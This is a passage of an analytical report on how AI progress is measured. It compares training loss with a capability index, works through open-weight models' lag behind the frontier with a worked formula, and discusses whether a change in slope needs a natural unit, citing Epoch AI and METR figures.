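Loss barely improved between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months later, while the AECI rose by 10 points. GPT-4.5 is also well ahead of o3 on loss, but 12 points behind it on the AECI. Loss can therefore improve more slowly even while capability grows quickly, if developers are putting more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

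The AECI figures add to the evidence that Anthropic started slowly. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in eleven months, or about 24 a year. The three Claude models gained about 15 a year. Kaplan chose these models to make a point about loss, so they aren't a fair sample, but the direction of the difference fits METR's first explanation.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared between companies. Anthropic proposes combining loss with other measures, including an index of general capability.

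### Counting months instead of points

One way to avoid units altogether is to ask how many months earlier another model reached the same score. Suppose an open-weight model has a score of s on date t, and F(u) is the highest score of any model by date u. Then

lag = t − (the latest date u on which F(u) ≤ s)

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the lag as long as higher scores stay higher. If g is strictly increasing, F(u) ≤ s exactly when g(F(u)) ≤ g(s), so the date is the same.

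In Epoch AI's 2026 fit, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026. That put it above GPT-5, at 150, but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so its lag was about five months. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model at the time, was 6.1 points ahead. If every point above 150 counted double, that lead would be 12.3 points, but the lag would not change.

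Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged on each day from January to late May 2026. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. The average gap was 8 points.

The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these runs. When it instead required the open model to score higher in the main fit, the lag grew to six months. At 15.5 points a year, the frontier takes about six months to gain 8 points, which fits the stricter result better. The lenient rule also makes the lag look shorter when scores are less precise, because a weaker model then beats a stronger one by chance more often.

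The lag between two groups can shorten even if the followers aren't catching up. If the gap stays at 8 points while both groups improve twice as fast, the lag falls from about six months to three. For the same reason, the lag alone doesn't show how fast either group is improving.

Changing the tests can alter the lag because it can change the order of the models. Even refitting an index with new results can reorder them. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the data behind Epoch AI's acceleration study, but slightly behind it in the 2026 fit. A larger change came with version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, when Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind it. Kimi had caught up with Astra on the old set of tests but not on the new one.

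The difference between public and private tests matters for the same reason. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. If such training had raised Kimi K2.6's score by 3 points, its true score would be 148.6, below GPT-5's, and its lag would be at least eight months instead of five. The lag can change this much because the frontier moves in steps, so a small loss of points can put a model behind a much older one. Epoch AI also says its estimate of the lag may be too low because leading companies don't always release their best models.

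### Whether a change of slope needs a natural unit

Nobody has shown that a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on a capability scale. This problem affects every claim about acceleration, but the lag avoids it. If an order-preserving function g stretches the scale, the measured slope becomes the original slope times g′, the amount of stretching at that score. A steady pace will therefore appear to double if g stretches the scale twice as much at the top as at the bottom.

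METR's time horizons show how much the measured pace of progress depends on the choice of unit. In METR's later estimates, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes was more than all earlier progress combined, yet it was only a little over one doubling. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning for general capability, since no fact about the models determines which unit is right.

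A change in slope can still be informative even though the index has no natural unit. Changing the zero point or the size of the unit doesn't change the ratio between two slopes, so only uneven stretching of the scale matters. Uneven stretching would affect every model that passes through the same scores, so if it alone caused the 2024 speed-up, all kinds of models should have sped up on reaching the stretched part. But in Epoch AI's separate comparison, models without reasoning training rose by only 6 points a year after September 2024, while the overall frontier rose by 14. Models with and without reasoning training both passed through the 130s, so the spacing of the scale can't explain the whole difference. The difference could still come from tests that favour reasoning models, because those tests would raise only the reasoning models' scores.

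The same reasoning limits how much of Anthropic's speed-up could come from the scale. If the AECI were stretched at the top, other developers' models would also appear to speed up there. Adding those models reduced the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, so unless their real progress slowed down, stretching can explain a factor of about 1.4 at most. The rest must have a cause specific to Anthropic, such as its slow start, a jump with the Mythos models or faster research.
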